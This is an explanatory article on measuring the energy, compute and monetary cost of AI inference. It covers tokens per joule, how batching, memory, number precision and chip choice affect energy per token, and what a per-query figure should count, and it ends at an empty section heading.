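# Measuring the cost of AI in energy, compute and money

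## What units can the cost of AI be measured in?

Running an artificial intelligence (AI) model uses electricity, occupies computers and costs money, so people state its cost in units of energy, computing work or money. Most published figures cover inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, and leave out the training that produced the model. To compare systems, engineers divide the total by some amount of output, usually measured in tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model takes in or produces.

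In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy use of Google's Gemini assistant. They noted that published estimates for similar tasks differ by a factor of ten, and attributed this to a lack of agreement about which equipment to count. Some of the confusion also comes from the units themselves.

### Energy and power

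Energy is measured in joules (J), and power, the rate of energy use, is measured in watts (W). One watt is one joule per second. Electricity bills use a larger unit of energy, the watt-hour (Wh), which is what a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. Calculating a device's energy use from its wattage also requires knowing how long it runs. For example, *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), describes a 40-watt bulb that uses 200 watt-hours in five hours.

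The AI industry blurs this difference in one of its favourite phrases, "tokens per watt". Take an imaginary AI chip that draws 600 watts and produces 2,000 tokens every second. In one second it makes 3.3 tokens for each watt it draws, and in one minute it makes 200, so "tokens per watt" has no fixed value until somebody names a period of time. What people mean is tokens per second per watt, a speed divided by a power, and there the seconds cancel. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, write the identity in general form:

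$$\frac{\text{throughput}}{\text{power}} = \frac{\text{work}/\text{time}}{\text{energy}/\text{time}} = \frac{\text{work}}{\text{energy}}$$

Tokens per second per watt is therefore the same quantity as tokens per joule. The imaginary chip uses 600 joules to make 2,000 tokens each second, which is 3.3 tokens per joule, or 0.3 joules per token.

Keynotes and research papers both use the loose phrase "tokens per watt", which nearly always means tokens per joule. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, uses it throughout his March keynote (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026), while NVIDIA's written highlights of the same conference (2026) have "tokens per second per watt". *The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "tokens per watt" above an equation that divides tokens per second by watts. O'Reilly's *Balancing Cost, Power, and AI Performance* has "Tokens per Watt" in a heading and "tokens per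 watt-second" in the text under it. The text is correct, since a watt-second is a joule.

Huang cares about the ratio because a data centre's power supply is fixed. A site with a one-gigawatt connection will never have two gigawatts, so the number of tokens it produces per joule determines how much it can sell.

### Tokens, and how a model answers

For English text, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives about 3.5 characters. The figures differ because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI separates input tokens, which the user or a program supplies, from output tokens, which the model generates. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, in which they work through a problem before giving the visible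 answer. OpenAI leaves these out of the answer text but bills them as output, so a two-line reply can be billed as thousands of tokens.

A language model answers in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole input at once. In the second, decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. To avoid recomputing the earlier text at every step, the system stores intermediate results, called keys and values, in memory and reuses them. This store is called the KV cache, and it grows with every token of the conversation.

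Providers usually group many requests into a batch, and at each step of decode the chip produces the next token for every request in the batch. Chen and colleagues use measurements of NVIDIA's H100 chip, which draws about 300 watts with one request in progress and about 600 watts with 128. The chip handles 128 times as many requests for about twice the power, so the energy per token depends heavily on how full the batch is. Memory limits the size of the batch. Chen and colleagues calculate that a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 spread over eight H100s has room for 256 conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but only 16 of about 64,000, because longer conversations have larger KV caches.

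### Chips, arithmetic and buildings

Four more terms come up constantly.

An **accelerator** is the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. It is in a server with an ordinary processor and memory, which also draw power.

A **FLOP**, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOPs measure how much arithmetic a task needs, whichever machine does it, while FLOPs per second measure how fast a machine is.

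**Utilisation** is the share of a machine's capacity that does useful work. It matters because a chip draws some power even when it has nothing to compute, and Chung and colleagues treat that power as waste when a GPU is half idle.

**Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Elsworth and colleagues report an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres, so cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 9% to the computing equipment's energy use.

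### What "cost" can mean

Two people who argue about what a model costs may be talking about different things. An engineer may mean the physical resources the work uses, measured in joules, FLOPs or chip-hours. These quantities depend on the model, the hardware and how the operator runs them, but not on the price of electricity.

The cost of AI can be measured as the money a provider spends to run a model. Electricity is only part of that, and often a small part. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) compares a server that pools many cheaper accelerators with a conventional GPU server in tokens per dollar, counting both the purchase price and the electricity. Tripling the power reading for the pooled server reduced its lead only slightly, because the purchase price was much larger than the electricity cost.

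The cost in money also includes the site, which Huang put at about $40 billion for one gigawatt, spread over 15 years, before any computers are installed. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects that "tokens per gigawatt", the measure Huang promotes, does not show this kind of up-front spending. Lockwood's own rough figure for capital spending on a gigawatt is $10 billion, a quarter of Huang's, but comparing the two would require knowing what each covers.

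Customers measure the cost of AI by the price they are charged. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed one model, gpt-6-astra, at $50 per million output tokens for standard service, $25 for jobs that can wait and $100 for fast service. Some of this fourfold difference may reflect real differences in resource use, since fast replies tend to need smaller batches, but customers can't tell how much from a price list. Huang expects a market with tiers from free to $150 per million tokens, with higher prices for faster service and larger models. Providers set prices for commercial reasons, so a price can be far above the provider's cost or, on a free tier, below it.

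Wherever a resource has a price, the same sum links the two:

$$\text{cost per unit of output} = \text{resource per unit of output} \times \text{price of the resource}$$

The cost of the imaginary chip's output depends heavily on which resource is counted. At 0.3 joules per token, a million tokens take 0.083 kilowatt-hours (kWh, thousands of watt-hours). EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives an average price of 9.64 cents per kWh for US industrial customers in August 2026, so the electricity costs 0.8 cents. The chip produces 7.2 million tokens in an hour. If an hour of its time costs $3.60, a figure invented for the example, a million tokens cost 50 cents in chip time, about sixty times the cost of the electricity.

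### What a complete figure has to name

A figure such as "0.3 joules per token" means little unless the reader knows which energy and which tokens were counted, and where the energy was measured.

Papers use "energy per token", or a similar name, for measures that can differ threefold for the same request on the same chip. Suppose a request has 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and the GPU uses 50 joules on prefill and 100 on decode. *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) divides decode energy by output tokens, which gives 0.2 joules per token. Chung and colleagues divide total GPU energy by output tokens, which gives 0.3. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) divides total GPU energy by input and output tokens combined, which gives 0.1.

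Elsworth and colleagues use the term "measurement boundary" for the list of activities whose energy is included in the total. In its glossary entry *Energy per token*, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis distinguishes two versions of that measure and warns that they are not interchangeable. The first uses readings from the accelerators during the run and covers only the chips. The second divides the power budget of the whole facility, including cooling, by the rate at which it produces tokens.

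Elsworth and colleagues found that Google's assistant used 1.72 times the energy of its busy accelerators once they included the servers' processors and memory, idle machines held in reserve, and the building's overhead. If the same ratio held for the imaginary request, its 0.3 joules per token would become 0.52. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating inference as the production of tokens from energy, therefore recommends that researchers publish PUE-adjusted power and utilisation next to any figure in joules per token.

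### One figure in every unit

The table gives the most common conversions. The energy factors are standard, as in Oregon State University's *Energy Units*. Dividing joules per token by 3.6 gives kWh per million tokens.

| Figure | Equals | Working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Wh | 3,600 J | 1 W for 3,600 seconds |
| 1 kWh | 3.6 million J | 1,000 × 3,600 |
| 0.24 Wh | 864 J | 0.24 × 3,600 |
| 0.3 J per token | 3.3 tokens per joule, or 3.3 tokens per second per watt | 1 ÷ 0.3 |
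| 0.3 J per token | 0.083 kWh per million tokens | 0.3 ÷ 3.6 |
| 0.083 kWh per million tokens | 0.8 cents of electricity | 0.083 × 9.64 cents |

Elsworth and colleagues report that the median text prompt to Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours (864 joules), the figure in the table. They compare this to a television that draws 100 watts, which uses the same amount of energy in just under nine seconds.

A measured figure can be converted through the whole chain of units. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), on graduate-level science questions. One NVIDIA B200 chip used 0.312 joules of GPU energy per output token, or 3.2 tokens per joule. The average answer, including its reasoning, was 7,035 tokens long and took 2,192 joules. That is 0.61 watt-hours, as much as the same television uses in 22 seconds. A million tokens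 take 0.087 kWh, which costs 0.84 cents at the industrial price and 1.25 cents at the average US commercial price of 14.47 cents per kWh.

Relating computing work to energy requires one more assumption. Course notes from the University of Illinois (2026) give a rule of thumb of one multiplication per parameter for each word produced, and about 100 billion multiplications per joule on the newest GPUs. If a token is treated as a word, Qwen 3 32B needs 32 billion multiplications per token, which the rule converts to 0.32 joules. This is close to the measured 0.312 joules, but the match is partly luck. On ordinary conversation, where the answers were shorter and the chip could hold a batch four times as large, the same model on the same kind of chip used 0.151 joules per token, although the rule gives the same number of multiplications. The number of joules per FLOP therefore depends on how the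 operator runs the machine.

Conversions like these can also reveal mistakes. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) write in *Token Arena* that one output token on an H100 takes roughly 0.1 to 1 watt-hour, or 360 to 3,600 joules. At the upper end, a single token would use four times as much energy as Google's median prompt. Their own table of 19 services running the same model has modelled values of 0.18 to 0.62 joules per token. The range in their sentence would fit the table if they meant joules rather than watt-hours.

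## How much energy does a token take, and why does it vary?

The energy a model uses per token depends on how it is run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured 0.091 joules per output token for Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA H100 chip. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured 84.8 joules per output token, more than 900 times as much, for the same model on the same type of chip. Both papers divided the chip's total energy by the number of output tokens. But the first test ran 64 short maths questions at once, while the second ran a single request with 8,192 tokens of input and stopped after 10 tokens of output.

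Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, measured 86 openly available models on six hardware platforms and concluded that energy per token is "not a property of the model alone". It also depends on the chip, the software and the requests.

### Reading the meter

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a power sensor on the circuit board, and programs read it through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The library keeps a cumulative energy counter in millijoules, so a researcher can measure the energy a run used by reading the counter before and after and subtracting. The library also reports power in watts, which a researcher has to sample repeatedly and add up over the run to get energy.

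Sampling power readings is riskier than using the counter. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the power readings of more than 70 GPUs. On the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, the readings covered only 25% of the running time, so the same 325-millisecond program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part the sensor caught. The readings were also off by up to 5%, or about 30 watts on a chip that draws 700. Vellaisamy and colleagues used the counter for all their energy results because the H100 and the H200 (a version with more memory) average power readings over a full second, and many of their runs were too short for that.

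A short test run gives a misleading figure for energy per token, even with a perfect meter. A server takes time to fill its batch, and the batch empties again as the last requests finish. Both times, the chip draws a lot of power but produces few tokens. Chung and colleagues therefore count energy and tokens only while the batch is full. Yang and Armour send the server 1.5 times as many requests as it will accept at once, so that there is always a queue, and discard the first 10% and last 15% of the run. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), whose method Chung and colleagues follow, explains that the aim is to reproduce a well-used service that runs for months, using a test set of limited size. By design, figures from such runs leave out a service's quiet hours.

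Many of the figures below come from a study by Chung and colleagues, which covers 46 models and seven tasks, including chat, graduate-level problem solving, code completion and video generation. They tested 1,858 combinations of model, task, batch size and number of chips on the H100 and the newer B200, and measured only the energy of the GPUs. They ran the language models with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program.

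### Static and dynamic power

A chip draws static power even when it has nothing to compute, and arithmetic and memory traffic add dynamic power. If a GPU uses only 60% of its computing units during a run, Chung and colleagues count about 40% of the static energy as wasted.

An idle GPU draws more power when a program, such as an AI model, is loaded on it. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) covers a working AI cluster and six generations of GPUs, and the difference was large on every GPU model in the study. Empty GPUs took up 24% of the GPU time assigned to jobs but used only 7% of the energy. Loaded but inactive GPUs took up less time than empty ones but used more energy.

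Vellaisamy and colleagues estimated the share of a request's energy that goes to this baseline. They measured the power draw with a model loaded but idle, and multiplied it by the length of each real run. The median share was 52%. It was 79% for single requests with short inputs and 10 tokens of output, and 31% for batches of 16 with long inputs and 512 tokens of output.

A chip's power draw alone is a poor measure of its efficiency. In the most efficient run, the chip drew 181 watts and used 0.19 joules per token. In the least efficient, it drew 516 watts and used 84.8 joules per token. Power differed by a factor of 2.8 and energy per token by a factor of 447, because the number of tokens produced each second differed so much.

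Delays elsewhere in the server also waste static power. When Chung and colleagues gave models images or video along with text, the server's CPU had to convert them before the GPU could start. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this conversion was the bottleneck. The GPU ran small batches with much of its memory empty, and a faster GPU would only have spent more of its time idle. Across three model sizes, energy per token was 1.1 to 5.2 times the text-only figure with images and 1.3 to 15 times with video.

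### Batch size

At every decode step the chip reads the model's parameters from memory, whether the step produces one token or several hundred. A larger batch spreads that work, and the static power, over more tokens. Verma measured the effect on one H100, in joules per output token:

| Model | 1 request | 16 requests | 64 requests | Power at 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.03 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 288 W |
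| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 259 W |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 446 W |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed weights (AWQ) | 8.16 | 0.60 | 0.227 | 357 W |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts | 6.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 263 W |

Between one request and 64, energy per token fell by a factor of 43 to 47 for the first three models and by factors of 36 and 32 for the other two.

Other studies report smaller gains, probably because they start from larger batches or run out of memory sooner. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Niu, Zhang and colleagues tested batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 with *TokenPowerBench*, an open-source tool that tracks the power of a server's GPUs, processors and memory through prefill and decode. Energy per token fell only two- to threefold over that range, mostly before 256. Yang and Armour compared a full server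 of eight H100s with the same server handling one request at a time, on long answers to maths and coding problems. Without batching, energy per token was 6.6 times higher on average (range 2.9 to 18.5), because the server produced tokens 11 times more slowly but drew only a third less power.

Larger batches make each user wait longer between tokens, because each step takes longer when it serves more requests. The energy savings also level off once the chip is fully busy. In Chung and colleagues' tests, this happened at around 512 requests for Qwen 3 Coder 30B A3B on a single B200. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger model spread over eight B200s, energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fit in memory.

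### Memory and the length of the answer

Longer conversations need larger KV caches, so long answers mean smaller batches.

Chung and colleagues show this with Qwen 3 32B, which can run with or without reasoning. In chat without reasoning, the average answer was 627 tokens long and used 95 joules, and one B200 chip could handle 512 conversations at once. On science problems with reasoning, the chip could handle only 128 at once. The average answer used 2,192 joules, 23 times as much, because answers were 11 times as long and each token used 2.1 times as much energy (0.312 joules against 0.151).

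The factor of 2.1 has two causes. When the researchers limited the chat workload to 128 conversations as well, it used 0.209 joules per token, so the smaller batch raises energy per token by a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the longer conversations, because the chip has to read a larger cache for each one at every step.

The pattern holds across all the models in the study. Problem solving averaged 4,625 joules per answer, about 25 times the chat average of 184.

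Within a long answer, later tokens take more energy than early ones. Yang and Armour let four reasoning models write up to 128,000 tokens and compared the first 8,000 tokens of output with the last. Energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9. The number of requests in progress had fallen to between 19% and 37% of its starting level because the caches had filled the memory, but the GPUs still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power.

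Long inputs also add energy through prefill. In Niu and colleagues' tests, energy per token for Llama 3 70B roughly tripled as prompts grew from about 2,000 to 10,000 tokens.

### A fixed cost plus a cost per step

Vellaisamy and colleagues describe the effect of output length with a simple formula. For a given model, chip, batch size and input length, the energy of a run that writes N tokens for each request is:

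$$E(N) = E_{\text{fixed}} + N \times E_{\text{step}}$$

$E_{\text{fixed}}$ is the energy that does not depend on the length of the output, mainly prefill and startup. $E_{\text{step}}$ is the energy the whole batch uses in one decode step, which adds one token to every answer.

One of their examples is Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on an H200 with a batch of 16 requests and about 4,000 tokens of input each. The batch used 1.19 kilojoules when each answer was 10 tokens long and 5.93 kilojoules when each was 512. Two measurements are enough to solve for both terms:

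$$E_{\text{step}} = \frac{5{,}930 - 1{,}190}{512 - 10} \approx 9.4 \text{ J}$$

$$E_{\text{fixed}} = 1{,}190 - 10 \times 9.4 \approx 1{,}096 \text{ J}$$

Each step writes 16 tokens, so one extra token takes about 0.59 joules. The fixed energy is about 68 joules per request, as much as writing 116 tokens.

A request with a 10-token answer uses 74 joules, of which 68 are fixed regardless of the answer's length. The researchers report this as 7.46 joules per token. A request with a 512-token answer uses 371 joules, five times as much, but only 0.72 joules per token because the fixed energy is spread over more tokens. An operator could therefore lower its energy per token by making its model's answers longer, but its electricity bill would rise.

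A straight line fits any two points, so the example cannot test the formula. The researchers also fitted lines through measurements at 10, 128 and 512 tokens, and published four representative results. Those lines were within 8% of the measured energy at 128 tokens and within 1% at 512, but they were off by 5% to 39% at 10 tokens. The estimate of 68 joules for the fixed part is therefore rougher than the estimate for each extra token.

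The formula also fails for very long answers, because each step uses more energy as the cache grows. In a batch of 16 with short inputs, Llama 3.2 3B used 0.34 joules per token for answers of 128 tokens and 1.60 for answers of 8,192. So as answers get longer, energy per token first falls and then rises.

The energy saved by batching also depends on the length of the input. When Llama 3.2 1B gave 10-token answers to 512-token inputs, a single request used 6.3 times as much energy per token as a batch of 16. With 4,096-token inputs, it used only 1.2 times as much. A few long prompts can be enough to keep a chip busy during prefill. On an H100, the same model took 25 milliseconds to process one 512-token prompt and 29 milliseconds to process four, which raised its efficiency from 85 to 220 input tokens per joule. With eight prompts, efficiency fell to 121 input tokens per joule.

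These experiments show the mechanisms better than they show typical energy use, because the researchers mostly ran the models in Transformers, a general-purpose software library, with its basic method of computing attention (the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones). Switching to an optimised method cut energy per token on one H100 by between 13% and 52%. Niu and colleagues found that vLLM and another specialised program used 25% to 40% less energy per token than Transformers, although they used more in prefill. For Llama 3.1 8B with 16 requests, Vellaisamy and colleagues found 0.55 joules per token on an H200, while Verma, who used vLLM, found 0.29 on the older H100. The difference in software probably explains much of this gap.

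### Active and total parameters

Larger models use more energy per token, but energy grows much more slowly than size. Niu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, which has 70 times the parameters of the 1B version, used 7.3 times the energy per token. This growth is sub-linear, although they call it "super-linear", because energy per parameter fell almost tenfold.

Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between size and energy further. They divide much of their network into blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. In Chung and colleagues' tests on the B200, Qwen 3 32B, a dense model that uses all its parameters for every token, used 3.56 times as much energy per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

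The total number of parameters still matters, because all of them have to be in memory. Qwen 3 235B A22B uses only 22 billion parameters per token, but it has to run on several GPUs, and Chung and colleagues found that it needed more energy per token than the dense 32B model.

Mixture-of-experts models are also inefficient on a lightly loaded chip. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. With one request and 10 tokens of output, Vellaisamy and colleagues measured 22.5 joules per token, 9.2 times the figure for the dense Llama 3.2 1B. With 16 requests and longer inputs, the ratio fell to 1.6. They suggest that routing tokens to experts, and the many small computations that follow, leave the chip underused until the batch is large. Verma's results only partly fit this explanation. Qwen3-30B-A3B used half as much energy as Qwen3-32B for a single request and 30%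 less with 64, both well short of a 3.56-fold saving.

### Number precision

Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, in a format called BF16. An 8-bit format, FP8, halves the memory needed and allows faster arithmetic. It also adds work, since the chip has to convert and rescale numbers along the way. Chung and colleagues compared the two formats on the same models and tasks and found that the result depends on the batch:

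| Batch size | FP8 used less energy | Range of FP8's energy against BF16 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 comparisons | 13% to 56% more | 30% more |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 12% less to 32% more | 1% more |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 29% less to no change | 11% less |

With a small batch, the chip cannot use its faster 8-bit arithmetic, and the extra conversions outweigh any savings. Qwen 3 Coder 480B was an exception and did worse with FP8 at every batch size. At the time, vLLM could not divide the FP8 version of this model evenly across GPUs, so some sat idle until the slowest had finished.

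Yang and Armour, who kept their servers full, found a more consistent benefit. FP8 used less energy in 27 of 28 comparisons, saving 27% on average, and the median benchmark score changed by only 0.15 points. The saving was 31% on a workstation GPU and 16% on a consumer one.

Niu and colleagues report an energy saving of about 30% for Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s. Their absolute figures for this model, 123 to 207 joules per token, look too high. At one setting they report 177 joules per token and 145 tokens per second, which implies a draw of 26 kilowatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per GPU. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, and they find that GPUs account for over 60% of a server's energy, so the total should be below about 1.2 kilowatts per GPU. The relative saving is easier to believe because it agrees with Yang and Armour's.

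Some low-precision formats save energy even in small batches. In Verma's tests of Qwen3-32B, AWQ, which compresses the stored parameters, usually to 4 bits, cut energy use by 36% for a single request and by 24% with 64 requests. AWQ reduces how much data the chip reads from memory at each step, and reading memory is most of the work when there is only one request.

### More chips and newer chips

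Spreading a model over more GPUs at the same batch size usually speeds up each answer but uses more energy per token. The GPUs spend time exchanging data, and each has less to compute. In Chung and colleagues' tests, adding GPUs at a fixed batch size raised energy per token in every case on the B200 and in 93% of cases on the H100.

Adding GPUs can reduce the energy used per token when memory limits the batch size. One H100, with 80 gigabytes of memory, could batch only 64 requests to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Two H100s could batch 2,048, and their lowest energy per token was 68% below the single chip's. A single B200, with 180 gigabytes, could already batch 3,072 requests, so adding a second brought no such gain.

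Energy per token also depends on how the operator divides the model across GPUs. Niu and colleagues compared two arrangements of Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100s. Splitting every layer across all 16 GPUs used 19% less energy per token than grouping the layers into four stages of four GPUs each, which left some GPUs idle while they waited for earlier stages.

Newer chips generally do more work per joule. To compare the B200 with the older H100 fairly, Chung and colleagues set a limit on the delay between tokens (50, 100 or 250 milliseconds) and picked the most efficient configuration of each chip that met it. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35%. Its energy use ranged from 82% less than the H100's to 53% more.

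The notable cases in which the B200 used more energy per token than the H100 came at the 50-millisecond limit. With Qwen 3 30B A3B, one B200 could meet the limit only with batches of 64 or fewer, while two H100s sharing the work could handle batches of 128. The larger batch more than made up for the H100's older design. A tight speed requirement can thus make several older chips more efficient than one new one.

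Vellaisamy and colleagues found that the H200 used 16% to 39% less energy per token than the H100 on dense models, but 22% more on OLMoE with a batch of 16 and short inputs.

Some comparisons between chips depend on what the sensors cover. Yang and Armour tested the GB10, a small desktop system that combines processor and GPU in one package, against the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation graphics card. According to its GPU sensor, the GB10 used 39% less energy than the card, but that sensor leaves out the GB10's main memory, while the card's sensor includes the card's memory. Counting the whole GB10 package, the GB10 used 3% more energy than the card.

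### Is energy per token a good headline figure?

Uptime Intelligence's *The problem with energy per token* (May 2026), written for data-centre operators, notes that the metric puts models and hardware on a common scale and that operators can convert it into money or carbon emissions. Its objection is that the same equipment can give very different results depending on how its owner runs it. Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026) adds that published benchmarks often reflect highly tuned systems running near capacity, while real businesses have uneven demand and long idle periods.

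Verma measured an H100 running Qwen3-8B with 64 requests at 259 watts and 0.10 joules per token, and an idle H100 at about 69 watts. If the chip is busy for 6 hours a day and idle for 18, it uses 1,554 watt-hours while busy and 1,242 while idle. Including the idle energy raises the figure to 0.18 joules per token, 80% above the benchmark. The gap is wider if the model stays loaded and keeps the idle chip well above 69 watts.

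Vellaisamy and colleagues raise a different objection, which also applies to a busy server. Energy per token can fall while total energy rises, as it did when the answers grew from 10 tokens to 512. They want operators to report energy per request as well as energy per token. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* also reports energy mainly per complete response, on the grounds that a single token is too small a unit to show what a service uses.

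*Position* defends energy per token on the condition that quality and speed stay fixed. A saving counts only if the model's benchmark scores stay within a stated tolerance and its replies stay within a stated delay. The paper's formula for a data centre's output keeps utilisation separate from energy per token:

$$\text{tokens per second} = \min\left(\frac{\text{computing capacity}}{\text{FLOPs per token}},\ \frac{\text{power}}{\text{joules per token}}\right) \times \text{utilisation}$$

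The smaller of the two fractions sets the limit. Where power is the limit, halving the joules per token doubles the possible output without any new electricity supply. The last factor accounts for idle time, and the paper puts it between 0.3 and 0.7 in practice. Including idle time answers much of Uptime Intelligence's objection for an operator planning capacity, but it helps less with estimating an electricity bill, because idle chips still draw power.

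This condition is hard to meet with published data. The paper compares models with about 65 billion parameters and lists 3.5 joules per token for a standard 16-bit model, 1.2 with 4-bit numbers and 1.1 with a compressed KV cache. These figures come from separate studies with different software and workloads, and the last used a batch size of 24, while the others used 8. The paper offers them only as a guide to the direction and rough size of the savings.

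Even when quality and speed are fixed, a fair comparison also needs requests with the same input and output lengths. In the Llama 3.2 1B example, energy per token changed tenfold with the length of the answer, although the model, chip, batch and input length stayed the same. Chung and colleagues come close to a fair comparison of the B200 and the H100, because they ran the same models on both chips, with the same sets of requests and the same limit on delay. Their median saving of 35% is therefore a better guide to the difference between the chips than two figures from separate studies would be.

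## How much energy does a query use, and what should be counted?

Chatbot companies count one user message and its answer as a query. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI put the energy of a typical query at 0.24 to 0.33 watt-hours. An older, widely repeated estimate is 3 watt-hours. One heavy user of a coding agent, a program in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, estimated that each of his messages took about 150 watt-hours. Most of this spread comes from differences in which equipment and which messages are counted.

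### From the chip to the building

The narrowest measurement boundary includes only the energy that accelerators use while they are working. Elsworth and colleagues used a wider boundary and took their measurements in May 2025 on the machines serving real Gemini app users.

They first listed every model the app relies on, including those that classify prompts, rank answers and choose which model should reply. They then found the servers that ran each model and read the power at the servers' power supplies, which feed the host (the ordinary processor and its memory) as well as the accelerators. For one server, the total energy is

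$$E_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{total}} \times t_{\text{total}} \times \text{PUE}$$

$P_{\text{total}}$ is the server's average power over an hour, $t_{\text{total}}$ is the time it spends assigned to the model, and the PUE adds the building's share. The researchers sum this over all servers and hours, then separate it into parts:

$$E_{\text{overhead}} = P_{\text{total}} \times t_{\text{total}} \times (\text{PUE} - 1)$$

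$$E_{\text{idle}} = P_{\text{idle}} \times t_{\text{idle}}$$

$$E_{\text{active}} = E_{\text{total}} - E_{\text{overhead}} - E_{\text{idle}}$$

$t_{\text{idle}}$ is the time the server has nothing to do, and $P_{\text{idle}}$ is the power it draws meanwhile. They split the active energy between the accelerators and the host in proportion to the power each draws. Finally, they divide every part by the number of prompts the model answered over a day or longer. The median text prompt came out like this:

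| Part | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processor and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 100% |

The last part, overhead, can be checked against Google's average PUE of 1.09. That PUE makes overhead 0.09 ÷ 1.09, or 8% of the total, which is 0.02 watt-hours. The idle machines are kept to absorb surges in traffic and to take over when others fail. That row includes only completely idle time. The energy wasted when a chip works on a half-empty batch is part of the 0.14 watt-hours.

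Elsworth and colleagues also repeated the calculation in the style of a benchmark, counting only the accelerators in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. The result fell to 0.10 watt-hours. Leaving out the host, idle machines and building overhead lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14, and restricting the calculation to those data centres lowers it to 0.10. With the host, idle machines and building overhead included, the same data centres would have given 0.17.

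The host's share depends on the work. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), researchers ran a coding agent on 50 programming tasks, using Qwen3.8-27B and two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. The whole system averaged 1,406 watts, of which the GPUs drew 785 and the CPUs 333, so GPU readings alone would have missed 44% of the energy. In Google's active servers, the accelerators used 70% of the energy and the host 30%. The test system served one agent at a time and its GPUs sat idle between bursts of work, so they probably did less work per watt of host power than they would in a busy service.

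### Training, manufacture, networks and devices

Google's energy figure leaves out training, data storage, the networks that carry a prompt to the data centre, and the user's device. Elsworth and colleagues exclude the outside networks and devices because Google does not control them, and they leave training to later work. They estimate that the network inside the data centre uses a negligible amount of energy for a text prompt.

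For a short chat, the user's device can use more energy than the data centre. A laptop that draws 50 watts uses 0.24 watt-hours in 17 seconds, as much as Google's servers used to produce the answer. If the user spends a minute reading it, the laptop uses 0.83 watt-hours, more than three times as much. Whether to count that energy depends on whether the laptop would have been on anyway.

Training is the hardest part to assign to a query. Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, propose a method for businesses to report the emissions of the AI services they buy. They treat a trained model as a capital good, like a factory, whose footprint should be spread over everything it produces. In their worked example, a company spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model, and training accounts for 32% to 56%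 of the resulting emissions. The range reflects different assumptions about how many tokens the model will produce before its developer retires it, a number that no developer of a frontier model publishes.

The training emissions attributed to each query depend on how many queries the model answers in its lifetime. Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 70B lists training emissions of 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e, a unit that combines all greenhouse gases). That is 0.011 grams per query if the model answers a trillion queries, and 1.1 grams if it answers ten billion. OpenAI's estimate of the electricity used by a median query corresponds to 0.15 grams of CO2e, so training would add less than a tenth of that amount in the first case and more than seven times that amount in the second.

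It is also unclear what counts as training. Bistline and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that final training runs use only a minority of developers' research computing. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs and models that are never released. When a company trains a small model on a large model's answers (called distillation), Bistline and colleagues suggest counting the energy used to produce those answers toward the small model, but not the energy used to train the large one. Because these questions are unsettled, they recommend that developers report training on a separate line.

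Hardware manufacturing fits more naturally in an emissions figure than in an electricity figure, and Elsworth and colleagues count it there. They attribute 0.033 grams of CO2e to the median prompt, of which 0.010 grams come mainly from manufacturing the servers and the rest from electricity.

### Which prompt is the median prompt?

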